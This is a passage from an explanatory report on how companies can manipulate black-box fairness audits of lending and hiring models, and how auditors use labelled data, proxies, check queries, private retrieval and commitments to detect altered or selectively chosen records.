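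No real lender would behave like this, if only because it would lose money on most of its new borrowers in group A. Verma and colleagues also searched among ordinary models for the most biased one that still matched the audited answers, and the gaps they found were well below the theoretical worst case. For logistic regression on the COMPAS data, the possible increase was very small after about 50 questions. The bias that a passed audit could miss therefore depends on how flexible the company's models are.

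### When clever questions lose their advantage

In the cut-off example, one answer about one applicant rules out hundreds of models. If the class contains every possible pattern of decisions, an answer about one applicant reveals nothing about anyone else. For that case, Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that the range of gaps the company could still have after the audit is exactly

2 − (share of group A questioned + share of group B questioned)

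The range is at most 2 because the gap can run from −1, where the company approves only group B, to +1, where it approves only group A. For the lender with 10,000 applicants, the range is 2 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 1.92. To narrow it to 0.10, which would allow an estimate within 0.05 of the truth, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of each group, or 9,500 people in total.

The formula depends only on how many people the auditor questions in each group, not on who they are, the order of the questions, or whether earlier answers guide later questions. A random sample with the same numbers from each group therefore does as well as any adaptive strategy. This also applies to the ideal auditor in the previous example, whose 400 questions would limit the gap in favour of group A to 0.92 instead of 0.96. The company could still approve all of group B and none of group A, so the total range would still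 be 1.92.

The theorem also covers the more common case in which the auditor does not know what class of models the company uses, or cannot check the company's claim about it. Every pattern of decisions is then possible as far as the auditor can tell. Even if a lender uses a simple scorecard, the ten-question audit proves nothing about the lender's model if the lender could have added a table of exceptions.

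Most real models fall between a single cut-off and complete freedom. Godinot and colleagues consider a lookup table that stores a limited number of approvals and refuses everyone else. If the table has room for 50 approvals and the auditor has found 45, the lender can approve at most five more people, so the auditor has learned a lot. If it has room for thousands, finding 45 barely limits whom the lender can approve.

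The argument also extends to models that can match any answers on an audit set of reasonable size and still follow some chosen pattern closely everywhere else. Machine learning researchers call this benign overfitting and have observed it in many large models. The chosen pattern is usually the correct answer, but a dishonest company could choose group membership instead. It would not have to lie during the audit, since it could train a model to give acceptable answers on the audited applications and discriminate on all the others. This result is weaker than the original theorem because it gives only a minimum for the range of possible gaps, but that minimum again does not depend on which individuals the auditor picks.

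Godinot and colleagues tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees (many small trees combined) in 500 configurations on three datasets. They measured capacity by checking how closely the best model in each class could fit random labels, because a class that can fit pure noise can fit any answers an auditor might record. They then drew random audit sets of 10% of each dataset and estimated the range of gaps that remained possible.

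The range grew with model capacity on all three datasets. For the most flexible model classes, it came close to the maximum of 2 on the income dataset (about 22,000 records) and the student dataset (395 records). Linear models left almost no room for manipulation on the larger datasets. On COMPAS, none of the model classes could fit random labels well, and the effect was much smaller.

On the income and COMPAS data, the configurations that predicted best on new cases had fairly low capacity and were easy to audit, so a company that only wants accurate predictions will often choose a model that leaves it little room to cheat. But a company can make cheating easier by picking a more flexible class of model, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most of the experiments. The experiments covered only yes-or-no models for data in tables, all much smaller than the models behind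 commercial AI services. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or some form of certification.

### What a pass still proves

A pass proves that the answers given met the threshold on the tested inputs. The result extends to the rest of the population only if the test data are independent of the model, a condition that Luck and colleagues set. Talwar (2026) drops this condition in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, because developers of large models often cannot rule out that test questions were in the training data. If the developer may have fitted the model to the sample, the model's outputs on that sample allow an accurate evaluation only when a few inputs make up most of what the model will face.

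A provider that alters its answers creates the same dependence more directly, because it chooses each answer after seeing the question. The auditor's confidence interval then no longer applies to the deployed model.

Some services receive the same inputs repeatedly. In Talwar's example, many people ask a transit agency's chatbot for the price of a monthly pass. It does not matter if the developer prepared the model for that question, as long as passengers get the same correct answer. Talwar's method tests the common inputs and counts every untested input as an error, so the result is conservative. In a collection of Reddit posts, 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all the words used, so a test of speech software on a moderate number of words could cover most of what it handles. A consistency rule would also be more useful for such a service, because the audited inputs are the ones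 users send. But hardly any two loan applicants have the same income, debts and credit history, so 400 audited applications cover almost none of the future ones.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a provider rarely has a reason to make itself look worse. Godinot and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that an auditor can prove misconduct by observing it, but would have to test every possible input to prove its absence. If the lender fails even though it could choose its answers, its main remaining defense is sampling error.

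Even if the lender passes, the auditor has a record of 400 decisions. If the lender told the auditor it would approve an application and then refused the same application from a real customer, the two decisions would contradict each other, whichever model produced them.

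## How can an auditor catch altered answers?

The provider in the last section got away with altered answers because the auditor did not know the right answers, had no other record of the model's decisions, and had shown the provider exactly which answers would count. Researchers have tried to change each of these conditions. Their methods don't need access to the model itself, but they all leave a provider some room to cheat.

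### Private data with known answers

An auditor may have its own labelled data, meaning cases for which it knows the correct answer. In an audit of a lender, this might be a file of past borrowers that records who repaid. In their 2025 paper on prior knowledge, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use such data for a second test alongside the fairness test. The auditor measures the share of the provider's answers that disagree with the labels. If that share exceeds a threshold, the auditor treats the provider as dishonest, even if the answers look fair. This is because a competent model gets most cases right, so a provider that changes answers to close a fairness gap will turn some right answers into wrong ones.

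Suppose the auditor knows the correct answer for all 400 applicants in the running example. The lender's real model gets 60 of them wrong, or 15%, and the auditor tolerates up to 72 errors, or 18%. The lender then reports 20 of its refusals in group B as approvals. If the model was right to refuse all 20, the error count rises to 80 and the auditor catches the lender. If the model was wrong to refuse half of them, the changes add ten errors and remove ten, so the count stays at 60 and the lender passes. If the model was wrong to refuse all 20, the count falls to 40, and the model appears more accurate than it is.

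The lender does not know the auditor's labels, but it knows its own model's scores. The model is most likely to have mistakenly refused applicants just below the cut-off, so a careful lender would change its answers for them first.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues calculate the chance of catching a provider that alters its answers as little as possible to appear fair. They assume that all models within the auditor's tolerance are equally likely, because the auditor cannot know how the provider trained its own. If the correct answers have the same approval rate in both groups, the chance is zero, because the smallest change that equalizes the provider's approval rates also brings its answers closer to the correct ones. The chance reaches 100% if the tolerance is so tight that hardly any fair set of answers fits within it, but then the auditor would also flag almost any provider that had honestly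 made its model fair. The researchers exclude these false alarms by assuming that an honest provider always stays within the tolerance.

In the experiments, some models predicted a feature of celebrity photographs, such as whether the person was smiling, and the auditor compared men and women. Others used US census data from Minnesota to predict whether a person had a job, and the auditor compared white people with everyone else. To simulate cheating, the researchers applied four standard methods for making models fairer, but only to the audit answers. These methods also work for cheating because closing a gap with the fewest changes to the answers is mathematically the same problem as repairing an unfair model. The methods hid differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, often a model's entire gap.

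The team then set the threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they could train for each task, and varied the audit set from 100 to 5,000 cases. For the smiling task, the unfairness that a provider could hide without crossing the threshold shrank to zero as the audit set grew. In the other three settings, it stayed above zero even in large audits. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a tight threshold. On harder tasks, models make more genuine errors, and a provider can hide false answers among them. The threshold was strict, because an honest provider with a slightly less accurate model would have exceeded it.

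Lending is a hard task in this sense because nobody can predict exactly who will repay. Suitable data are also scarce, because a lender learns whether people repay only by lending to them. Records of past borrowers therefore contain little about the kind of people lenders refuse.

All of this protection depends on keeping the labels and the threshold secret from the provider. A provider that knows both can search for answers that are fair and close enough to the labels to pass. Such answers must exist, or no fair provider could pass. An auditor gains nothing from a public dataset if the provider knows which one it is. Knowing the provider's class of model doesn't help either, because the provider declared it. Even a private dataset may lose its value after one audit, since the provider has seen the cases and could pay someone to label them. It is therefore safer for the auditor to collect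 new cases for each audit.

### A second source that only roughly matches

An auditor without labelled data may still be able to observe some of the deployed model's decisions, for example by applying for a loan through a lender's ordinary website. If this trusted source and the audit interface recorded the same cases in the same form, a single discrepancy would show that the auditor and the users had received different answers. But the two usually record cases differently. A recruitment company's audit interface may have a field for gender, while real applicants upload a CV.

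In their paper on imperfect sources, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a *proxy*, a rule that predicts, from a case in the trusted source, what the audit interface should return if the provider is honest. Their example guesses gender from the last letter of a French first name. Names ending in a, e or i count as female, names ending in h or y get a random guess, and the rest count as male. The rule was right for 94.2% of the people in their data. But those people shared only 20 first names, the ten most popular for girls and the ten most popular for boys in France in 2024, so the rule could do worse on a real list of applicants.

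The auditor compares the proxy's predictions with the audit interface's answers and counts the inconsistencies. An honest provider will produce some too, because the proxy makes mistakes. With 127 comparisons and an error rate of 5.8%, the auditor should expect about seven:

127 × 0.058 ≈ 7.4

The actual number of inconsistencies varies by chance and follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. The auditor picks an alarm level that an honest provider would rarely exceed. Here that level is 12, which an honest provider would exceed in only about 3% of audits.

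Altered answers push the count up. If the provider has altered a share *g* of the answers, the chance of an inconsistency in each comparison is

*g* × 0.942 + (1 − *g*) × 0.058

because an altered answer shows up when the proxy is right, and an honest answer looks inconsistent when the proxy is wrong. The lender in the running example altered 20 of 400 answers, so *g* is 0.05 and the auditor should expect about 13 inconsistencies instead of seven. By this formula, the auditor would catch the lender slightly more than half the time. Comparing all 400 answers would raise the chance to about 94%.

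The auditor is less likely to catch a provider that needs to change only a few answers. Under the 80% rule, the lender needs only six false approvals. In 127 comparisons, six false answers out of 400 would add fewer than two inconsistencies to the seven the auditor expects anyway, so the auditor would catch the lender only about one time in eight.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method on the income-prediction model from the previous section, whose simulated provider changed 32% of women's unfavourable predictions. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, they report a 70% chance of detection, which is lower than their own formula suggests. If 32% of all compared answers had been false, the auditor would have seen about 43 inconsistencies and could hardly have missed them. They do not explain the difference, but it may be partly because women's unfavourable predictions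 were only some of the answers. The estimates for the lender above could be too optimistic for the same reason.

The chance of detection can also be lower than 70%. With other ways of choosing which answers to change, it ranged from 37% to 80%. It was lowest when the provider changed the predictions of the women who had come closest to a favourable one. A provider trying to avoid detection would presumably do the same, so 37% is a better guide than 70% to the chance of catching it.

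Severe discrimination was much easier to catch. On the COMPAS data, the team trained a model that gave one group almost no favourable predictions. To pass the audit, the simulated provider had to change so many answers that the auditor caught it nearly every time, however the auditor divided its limited queries between measuring fairness and checking for inconsistencies. This division matters more when discrimination is moderate.

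The auditor must not rely on the provider for the proxy's error rate or for the data used to estimate it. Suppose the lender persuades the auditor that the proxy is right only 89.8% of the time, not 94.2%. The auditor would then expect 13 inconsistencies in 127 comparisons from an honest lender, the same number that the 20 false answers produce. More comparisons would not help, because the expected and actual numbers would grow in proportion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues want auditors to estimate the error rate from outside sources such as censuses and surveys, and they compare this to the rule that financial auditors must be independent of their clients.

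A census is a good source for a rule about names, but it does not help when the inconsistencies come from the provider's own systems. For example, a fault made TikTok's research tool leave out public videos, and outsiders had no independent record of how often this happened. The method also assumes that the provider does not recognise the auditor on its public website. Auditors can make recognition harder by changing their internet addresses and imitating ordinary users, but they cannot rule it out.

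### Check queries

An auditor with very little outside information can still catch altered answers by using *check queries*, which some papers call canaries. A check query is an audit input for which the auditor already knows the deployed model's true answer, perhaps from submitting the same application through the public website. The auditor mixes a few of these into the audit set and can detect tampering if the provider changes the answer to even one of them.

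In their 2026 paper, Godinot and colleagues give the chance of detection as

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*

where *m* is the number of altered answers, *n* is the size of the audit set and *k* is the number of check queries. The remaining term, *q*, is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. A check query exposes the provider only if the provider does not recognise it and happens to alter it, which has probability *q* × *m*/*n*. The provider escapes only if this happens for none of the *k* check queries.

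For the lender, *m*/*n* is 20/400, or 0.05. If *q* is 0.8, each check query has a 4% chance of exposing the lender. The chance of exposing it at least once is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%, with ten check queries and about 87% with 50. The auditor would need 74 to reach 95%.

The formula treats every answer as equally likely to be false, but the lender's 20 false answers are all among the 110 people it refused in group B. An auditor who took all ten check queries from those refusals would have a 79% chance of catching the lender, instead of 34%. A lender that expected this could report some of its approvals in group A as refusals instead, which closes the gap just as well. If the auditor takes five check queries from group B's refusals and five from group A's approvals, the chance of catching the lender is at least 50%, however it divides its changes between the two groups.

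Verma and colleagues use similar reasoning to choose an audit set. They start with the people closest to the model's decision boundary, whose decisions are the most likely to change. In their experiments, this limited what a company could change after the audit more than choosing people at random did, especially for neural networks. An auditor could pick check queries the same way, but would need to know how close each applicant was to the cut-off, which a yes-or-no answer does not reveal.

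A mismatch on a check query is strong evidence of altered answers only if the deployed model would have given the same answer both times. An honest lender could look guilty if it updated its model between the check and the audit, or if the model's answers vary at random. Godinot and colleagues also suggest taking the known answers from crowd workers. This is riskier because crowd workers can say what the answer should be, but not what the deployed model would output. A model error would then look like an altered answer, unless the auditor used only cases too easy for the model to get wrong.

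### Hiding which answers count

A provider that knows the audit set can change exactly as many answers as it needs to pass. To prevent this, Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides the audit set inside a larger pool:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a pool of cases, say 2,000 loan applicants.
2. The provider labels the whole pool with its model's decisions and sends the auditor a digest of the labels.
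3. The auditor picks 400 applicants at random and retrieves their labels without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from those 400 labels.

The retrieval uses *private information retrieval*, a family of methods for looking up an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it is. In the version Godinot and colleagues use, the auditor prepares a list of numbers, with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else, and encrypts each number. The provider can calculate with the encrypted numbers but cannot read them. It multiplies each number by the label at that position and adds up the results. Every term except the wanted label is zero, so the sum is an encrypted copy of that label, which only the auditor can decrypt. In practice the provider arranges the labels in a grid, so the auditor's list can be much shorter than the pool.

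Godinot and colleagues measured only roughly one millisecond of computation per lookup for a 128 KiB database, which could hold about a million yes-or-no labels. Running the lender's model on encrypted applications would hide the auditor's choice even better, because the two sides would not need to agree on a pool, but it is far slower and often requires changes to the model.

Private information retrieval hides the auditor's queries from the company. Godinot and colleagues also want to keep the auditor from learning the other 1,600 labels, since a company may regard its model's decisions as a trade secret. Ordinary private information retrieval does not guarantee this, but a stronger tool called oblivious transfer does.

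The retrieval scheme, from de Castro and Lee's *VeriSimplePIR* (2024), also stops the provider from changing labels during the audit. The digest binds the provider to one fixed database, even if the provider computed the digest dishonestly, and the auditor rejects any reply that does not match that database. Without such a check, the provider could alter a single label and tell from the auditor's reaction whether the auditor had requested it.

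However, the digest fixes only the labels, not the deployed model. If the lender altered the labels before sending the digest, the labels the auditor retrieves would match it but still be false.

### Does a larger pool make cheating easier to detect?

The chance of detecting altered answers depends on the share of answers that are false. Godinot and colleagues argue that a provider is easier to catch when it does not know which answers count, because it must then alter many more. It does have to alter more, but a larger pool of answers does not by itself change the share that are false, and neither does a larger audit set.

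Suppose the pool has 1,000 applicants from each group and the same approval rates as before. The lender must alter 100 labels to reach the limit, which is still one in twenty. Ten check queries would therefore still have a 34% chance of catching the lender.

The protocol instead helps the auditor because of sampling error. If the gap in the pool is exactly 0.05, a random sample of 400 applicants will show a larger gap about half the time. A lender that knew the audit set could adjust its answers until they passed, but one that doesn't must either risk failing or narrow the gap further as a safety margin. Removing the gap completely would mean altering 150 labels, or 7.5%. Ten check queries would then catch the lender 46% of the time and 50 would catch it 95% of the time, up from 34% and 87%.

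Even then, the lender would pass only about three audits in four, the same rate as an honest lender with no gap. The auditor could use a larger audit set to avoid flagging honest lenders, but dishonest ones would then need a smaller safety margin.

Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider will pass with a chosen probability if it alters this many labels:

(true gap − permitted gap + safety margin) × size of the smaller group in the pool

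The safety margin is √(2 ln(4/*d*)/*s*), where *d* is the risk of failing that the provider accepts and *s* is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. If a lender accepts a 5% risk and the audit set has 200 applicants per group, the margin is 0.21. That is four times the permitted gap, so the lender could not achieve this margin even by eliminating its own gap.

This theorem gives a number of alterations that is enough, but it does not prove that the provider needs that many. The margin is cautious, so a provider may need far fewer. The theorem therefore cannot show how much harder the protocol makes cheating.

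The experiments have the same limitation. Godinot and colleagues used pools twice the size of the audit set and set the permitted gap at half of each model's true gap. The simulated provider accepted a 20% risk of failing. The table gives the results for an auditor with 50 check queries and *q* = 0.8.

| Dataset and groups compared | Altered answers, known audit set | Altered answers, hidden audit set | Chance of detection, known audit set | Chance of detection, hidden audit set |
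|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| COMPAS, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The provider alters about four times as many answers when the audit set is hidden. One doubling comes from the size of the pool, which has no effect on detection. The other is a doubling in the share of false answers, caused by the safety margin. This margin was larger than the permitted gap in every case, so Godinot and colleagues had the provider remove its whole gap instead of half of it.

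A real provider would probably alter fewer answers. For COMPAS by race, a standard calculation of the sampling error suggests that about 94 alterations, rather than 156, would be enough to pass 80% of the time. With 50 check queries, the auditor would then have about a 75% chance of catching the provider. That is still better than the 68% for a known audit set, but most of the improvement shown in the table is gone.

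The HateDay results show that check queries work poorly when a few false answers are enough to hide the gap. Godinot and colleagues recommend large pools with enough people from each group. The pool must also resemble the provider's real customers, because the provider knows who is in it and could treat only those people fairly.

### Spreading the audit across ordinary users

An auditor can also hide an audit by running it through the ordinary service. A single regulator may find this difficult, since it rarely has thousands of realistic job applications or patient records. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals, employers and civil-society groups each send their own cases and combine the results. The paper assumes that the provider cannot tell these queries from those of other users and so answers them in the same way.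 If so, the answers come from the deployed model, and the provider cannot alter them for the audit alone.

The participants do not have to share their cases, which may be confidential. Each one reports four numbers: how many people from group A it asked about, how many of them received a positive decision, and the same two figures for group B. The gap calculated from everyone's combined numbers is the same as the gap from one large audit. Averaging the participants' own gaps would not give the same result, because each participant sees a different mix of people. When Biswas and colleagues divided one dataset very unevenly among 20 auditors, many of them measured a gap in the wrong direction.

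But the result now depends on the auditors being honest, and a provider could recruit some of them. In one simulation, a language model judged whether online comments were toxic, and its rates for comments about Christians and about Muslims differed by 0.23. When two dishonest auditors joined 20 honest ones and reported invented numbers, the measured gap fell within the permitted range.

To defend against this, Biswas and colleagues divide the audit into rounds and limit how many queries each auditor can report per round. Each auditor also compares the others' new figures with their earlier ones and gives less weight to those whose figures are inconsistent. An honest auditor's figures stay fairly stable because it draws from the same set of cases in every round, while a dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out the honest results. In their experiments, very or moderately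 unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models just outside the permitted range were harder to catch because a small error was enough to change the verdict.

The simulated dishonest auditors each colluded with the provider but not with one another. A provider that had recruited several auditors would have good reason to coordinate them. It might also recognise audit queries, as Meta did when it tracked the search terms used by Japanese regulators.

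## What can be concluded from data and explanations that the provider chooses?

Every entry in the lender's spreadsheet of 400 past decisions, with 104 approvals in group A and 96 in group B, could be true. A lender that approves 60% of group A and 45% of group B has made thousands of decisions, so it can easily find 400 real ones in which the approval rates differ by only 0.04, and every applicant listed would confirm their decision.

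The lender could also get a favorable sample without picking people one by one. If it drew 200 people at random from each group, about one draw in fifty would show a gap of 0.05 or less by chance. It could keep drawing and send the auditor the sample it liked best.

### Choosing which decisions to publish

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) examines whether an outsider could detect this kind of selection. A provider can simply sort past decisions into four piles, approved and refused for each group, and take as many from each as suits the provider. But if, for example, approval depends on income, a sample with too few approvals in group A will make that group look poorer than it is, and someone who knows the real distribution of incomes may notice.

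The method hits the same fairness target but picks the records that keep the sample as close as possible to the full set. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one collection's records would have to move to match the other.

In the loan experiment, a simulated lender approved 70% of one group and 50% of the other, based on income and a bonus for the favoured group. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, with about 60% approved in each group. The auditor had a separate random sample of 200 people from the same population and knew that income was the only factor besides group that affected decisions. The auditor compared incomes in the two samples with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the income level where the samples differ most in the share of people earning less. The test flagged the published sample about 5% of the time, the same rate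 as for an honest sample.

The test has little power here because the lender needs to distort the data only slightly. In the favoured group, 30% of the real applicants earned too little for approval, compared with 40% in the published sample. With about 100 people per group in each sample, a standard test can reliably detect only differences of about 19 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 370 people per group in both samples. The lender's approval rate for each group would have revealed the distortion immediately, but the auditor's reference sample contained no decisions.

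Real applicants have many characteristics, and Fukuchi and colleagues found that tests were even weaker when they compared all these characteristics at once. They therefore compared Wasserstein distances directly for the COMPAS records and a census dataset. On COMPAS, the selected sample was no further from the auditor's reference data than an honest random sample was. They also proved that a small Wasserstein distance limits what an auditor can detect, even if the auditor knows the true distribution, but the proof covers only the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

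*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) considers a checker with much more information, a supervisory authority that can see all the company's records, including the decisions. The authority applies seven tests to the sample that the company gave its auditor. The company knows the tests and keeps drawing samples until one passes. The table shows the highest ratio between the two groups' approval rates that the company reached without failing any test. The usual requirement is 0.80.

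| What the model predicts | Ratio in all records | Best undetected ratio, 10% sample | Best undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

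The company reached the required 0.80 on three of the seven datasets. Two of these started not far below it. The third was the fraud data, where only about 1% of cases are positive. A 10% sample of 2,000 records therefore contains about 20 positives, and exchanging a few of them changes the ratio greatly. On the other four datasets, the tests kept the company well below 0.80.

An authority that holds all the records can measure fairness by calculating the ratio directly, without a sample. The tests are useful for showing that the company misled its auditor. For auditors without that access, Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples and a combination of tests, and advise against letting the company choose the records.

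### Explanations that look fairer than the model

A provider may offer an explanation instead of records. One common kind is a surrogate, a simple model (such as a short list of if-then rules) that imitates a complicated one. Its fidelity is the share of decisions on which the two models agree. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) searched for surrogates that had high fidelity and looked fairer than the model they explained.

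On the Adult income data, the original model had a demographic parity gap of 0.13. The best surrogate matched 91% of its decisions and had a gap of 0.058. A standard tool for ranking the factors behind a model's decisions ranked gender second for the original and last for the surrogate. On data about reoffending in Florida, the gap fell from 0.17 for the original to 0.08 for the surrogate, but the surrogate matched only 75% of the original's decisions, and an auditor might well reject an explanation that inaccurate.

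A provider can deceive an auditor even with a high-fidelity surrogate. The lender in the running example could hide a gap of 0.10 by altering 20 of 400 answers, so it could hide a gap just as large with a surrogate that agrees with 95% of its decisions.

Explaining a single refusal is easier because the surrogate has to match only one decision and look fair among similar people. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this for 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction from the Adult model. For each woman, they found a surrogate that made the same prediction and showed no gap.

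Their surrogates for whole groups fitted new people slightly less well than the people they were built to explain, which suggested that an auditor could expose the surrogates by adding more cases. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can carry over to new people and even to other models.

Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, proposed a way to detect fairwashed explanations. People who suspect discrimination give the auditor their data and the decisions they received, and the auditor compares these decisions with the surrogate's, separately for each group. An honest simplification should make similar mistakes in both groups, while a fairwashed one has to make different mistakes in each. Suppose the lender's surrogate approves 20 of the 110 people whom the lender refused in group B,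 and matches every other decision. Its overall fidelity is 95%, but it approves 18% of the refused applicants in group B and none of those in group A.

Even an honest surrogate tends to understate unfairness. Let *T* be the share of approved people whom the surrogate also approves, and *F* the share of refused people whom it approves. If both are the same in the two groups, then

surrogate's gap = true gap × (*T* − *F*)

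With *T* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.10, the lender's gap of 0.15 becomes about 0.13. Shamsabadi and colleagues call this difference irreducible, because it disappears only if the surrogate is perfect or the model is fair. By the same formula, a provider could hide a gap by supplying a crude explanation. With *T* = 0.70 and *F* = 0.37, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem because the surrogate's mistakes are spread evenly across them. The auditor therefore has to require high fidelity too.

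Shamsabadi and colleagues also tested their detector against a provider that knew how it worked. For a COMPAS model with a gap of 0.214, the provider could escape a loose alarm threshold by presenting a faithful surrogate that showed no gap. When the threshold was halved, the surrogate had to show a gap of at least 0.107, so the provider could still hide half of the model's gap. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attribute this weakness to the auditor having only the provider's own decisions to compare against, which the provider knows perfectly.

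One advantage of the detector is that users supply the decisions, so the provider cannot alter them. An auditor could also use those decisions to calculate the gap directly, but only for the people who complained, and the lender presumably refused most of them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much a legally required audit can depend on supplied data. Since July 2023, employers have needed a yearly bias audit to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools. An independent auditor must compare results by sex and race, and the employer must publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to stop using a tool with a low one.

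The figures normally come from historical data, which employers collect while using the tool. If there isn't enough, the auditor may use other data, which the rules call test data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool and what evidence to collect. The employer is legally responsible for the audit, even if a software vendor built the tool. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from both employers and vendors. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by staff of an auditing firm, also discusses data reliability among the problems with these audits.

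For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for published results and found 116 audits, many with serious gaps. Some pooled data in ways readers could not follow, and applicants' sex or race was often missing. Suppose an audit shows that 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The impact ratio is 0.80, which just meets the 80% rule. If the audit left out 40 more women because they did not state their sex, and 10 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often have hidden a ratio below 0.80 in this way. They also mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors pick the data or models with the best-looking results.

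In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist" or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. In the reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.80. Employers who disliked their results may not have published them, so this figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

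In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city agency had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, the Comptroller's office wrote in a newsletter reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). These findings concern compliance with the law's duties, not how often employers gave their auditors selective or false records.

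### What a hash of the records would change

A published digest would stop the lender from secretly editing its spreadsheet later. It would also be an improvement in New York, where Gerchick and colleagues saw employers and auditors replace old audits with new ones at the same web address. A digest of the old file would have shown that the new one was different, but only someone with a copy of the old file could have said what had changed.

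A digest of the provider's data does not show that the data are representative or accurate, because the provider can compute it from a flattering selection or false entries. Similarly, a digest of a surrogate does not show that the surrogate's rules describe the model. Yadav (2025), in *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, suggests that commitments and zero-knowledge proofs could prevent manipulated explanations, but presents this as future research.

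A digest is more useful if it covers all the lender's decisions and the lender publishes it before anyone chooses a sample. The auditor can then pick 400 records using random numbers the lender could not predict, so the lender can no longer select a flattering sample from the full set of records. If the lender has hashed each record separately, with a different secret random number for each, the auditor can check those 400 without seeing the others.

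The provider can still leave people off the list. Suppose it has decided on 5,000 applications from each group, with the usual approval rates. Omitting about 910 of the 2,750 people it refused in group B would raise that group's apparent approval rate to 55%, enough to pass. It could instead reach 55% by listing 500 of those refusals as approvals. Random samples from either list would reproduce the false rate.

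Approved loans leave traces in the lender's accounts and in customers' bank records. Refusals leave far fewer, so the records a lender gains most by omitting are also the ones whose absence is hardest for an outsider to detect. The auditor also needs access to the provider's systems, and auditors in New York often struggled to get even the data that the law required.

### Records from the people concerned

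Refused applicants can help an auditor check the lender's data. If the lender has omitted 910 of the 2,750 refusals in group B, an auditor who finds ten of these 2,750 people at random has a 98% chance of finding at least one who is missing from the list. If the lender has instead recorded 500 of the refusals as approvals, the chance of finding at least one contradiction among ten people is 87%. An auditor who finds a single mismatch should investigate further, because it could be a clerical error.

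The auditor needs far fewer people for this check than for measuring the gap, and they do not have to be representative of all applicants. But the calculation fails if the lender can guess who will come forward and keeps those people's records accurate. Volunteers are also hard to find when people do not know that a model judged them, which the Comptroller's office found was often true of job applicants in New York.

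Donated records also have limits. *Access Denied* (2025), which compares different kinds of access, notes that auditors who work with donated data may have neither the model nor its outputs. They may know what an applicant submitted but not how the system scored it. People can also misremember or alter the records they donate, and a provider could recruit some donors, as it could recruit dishonest auditors in a shared audit.

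Applicants could instead commit to their data when they apply. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) has each person who uses a service also send the auditor a commitment to what they submitted. The provider cannot later change an applicant's income or group without creating a mismatch, and a commitment with no matching record would suggest that the provider left someone out. Franzese and colleagues designed this partly to stop a provider from passing an audit with an "easy" dataset that does not resemble its real customers.

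This works only for future decisions, and only if nearly all applicants take part, so in practice their software must send the commitment automatically. A lender could also invent about 1,100 applicants from group B, each with a valid commitment, and approve them all, which would raise that group's approval rate from 45% to 55%. Requiring a signature tied to an official identity would make this much harder, but applicants would have to give up some privacy. Even a genuine signature shows only who submitted the information, so it would not reveal that an applicant had misstated their income.

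## If the auditor receives the model itself, can it tell whether that model is in use?

A provider that hands over its model's weights has less control over what the auditor learns. Researchers disagree about whether auditors need that much access.

### The dispute over black-box audits

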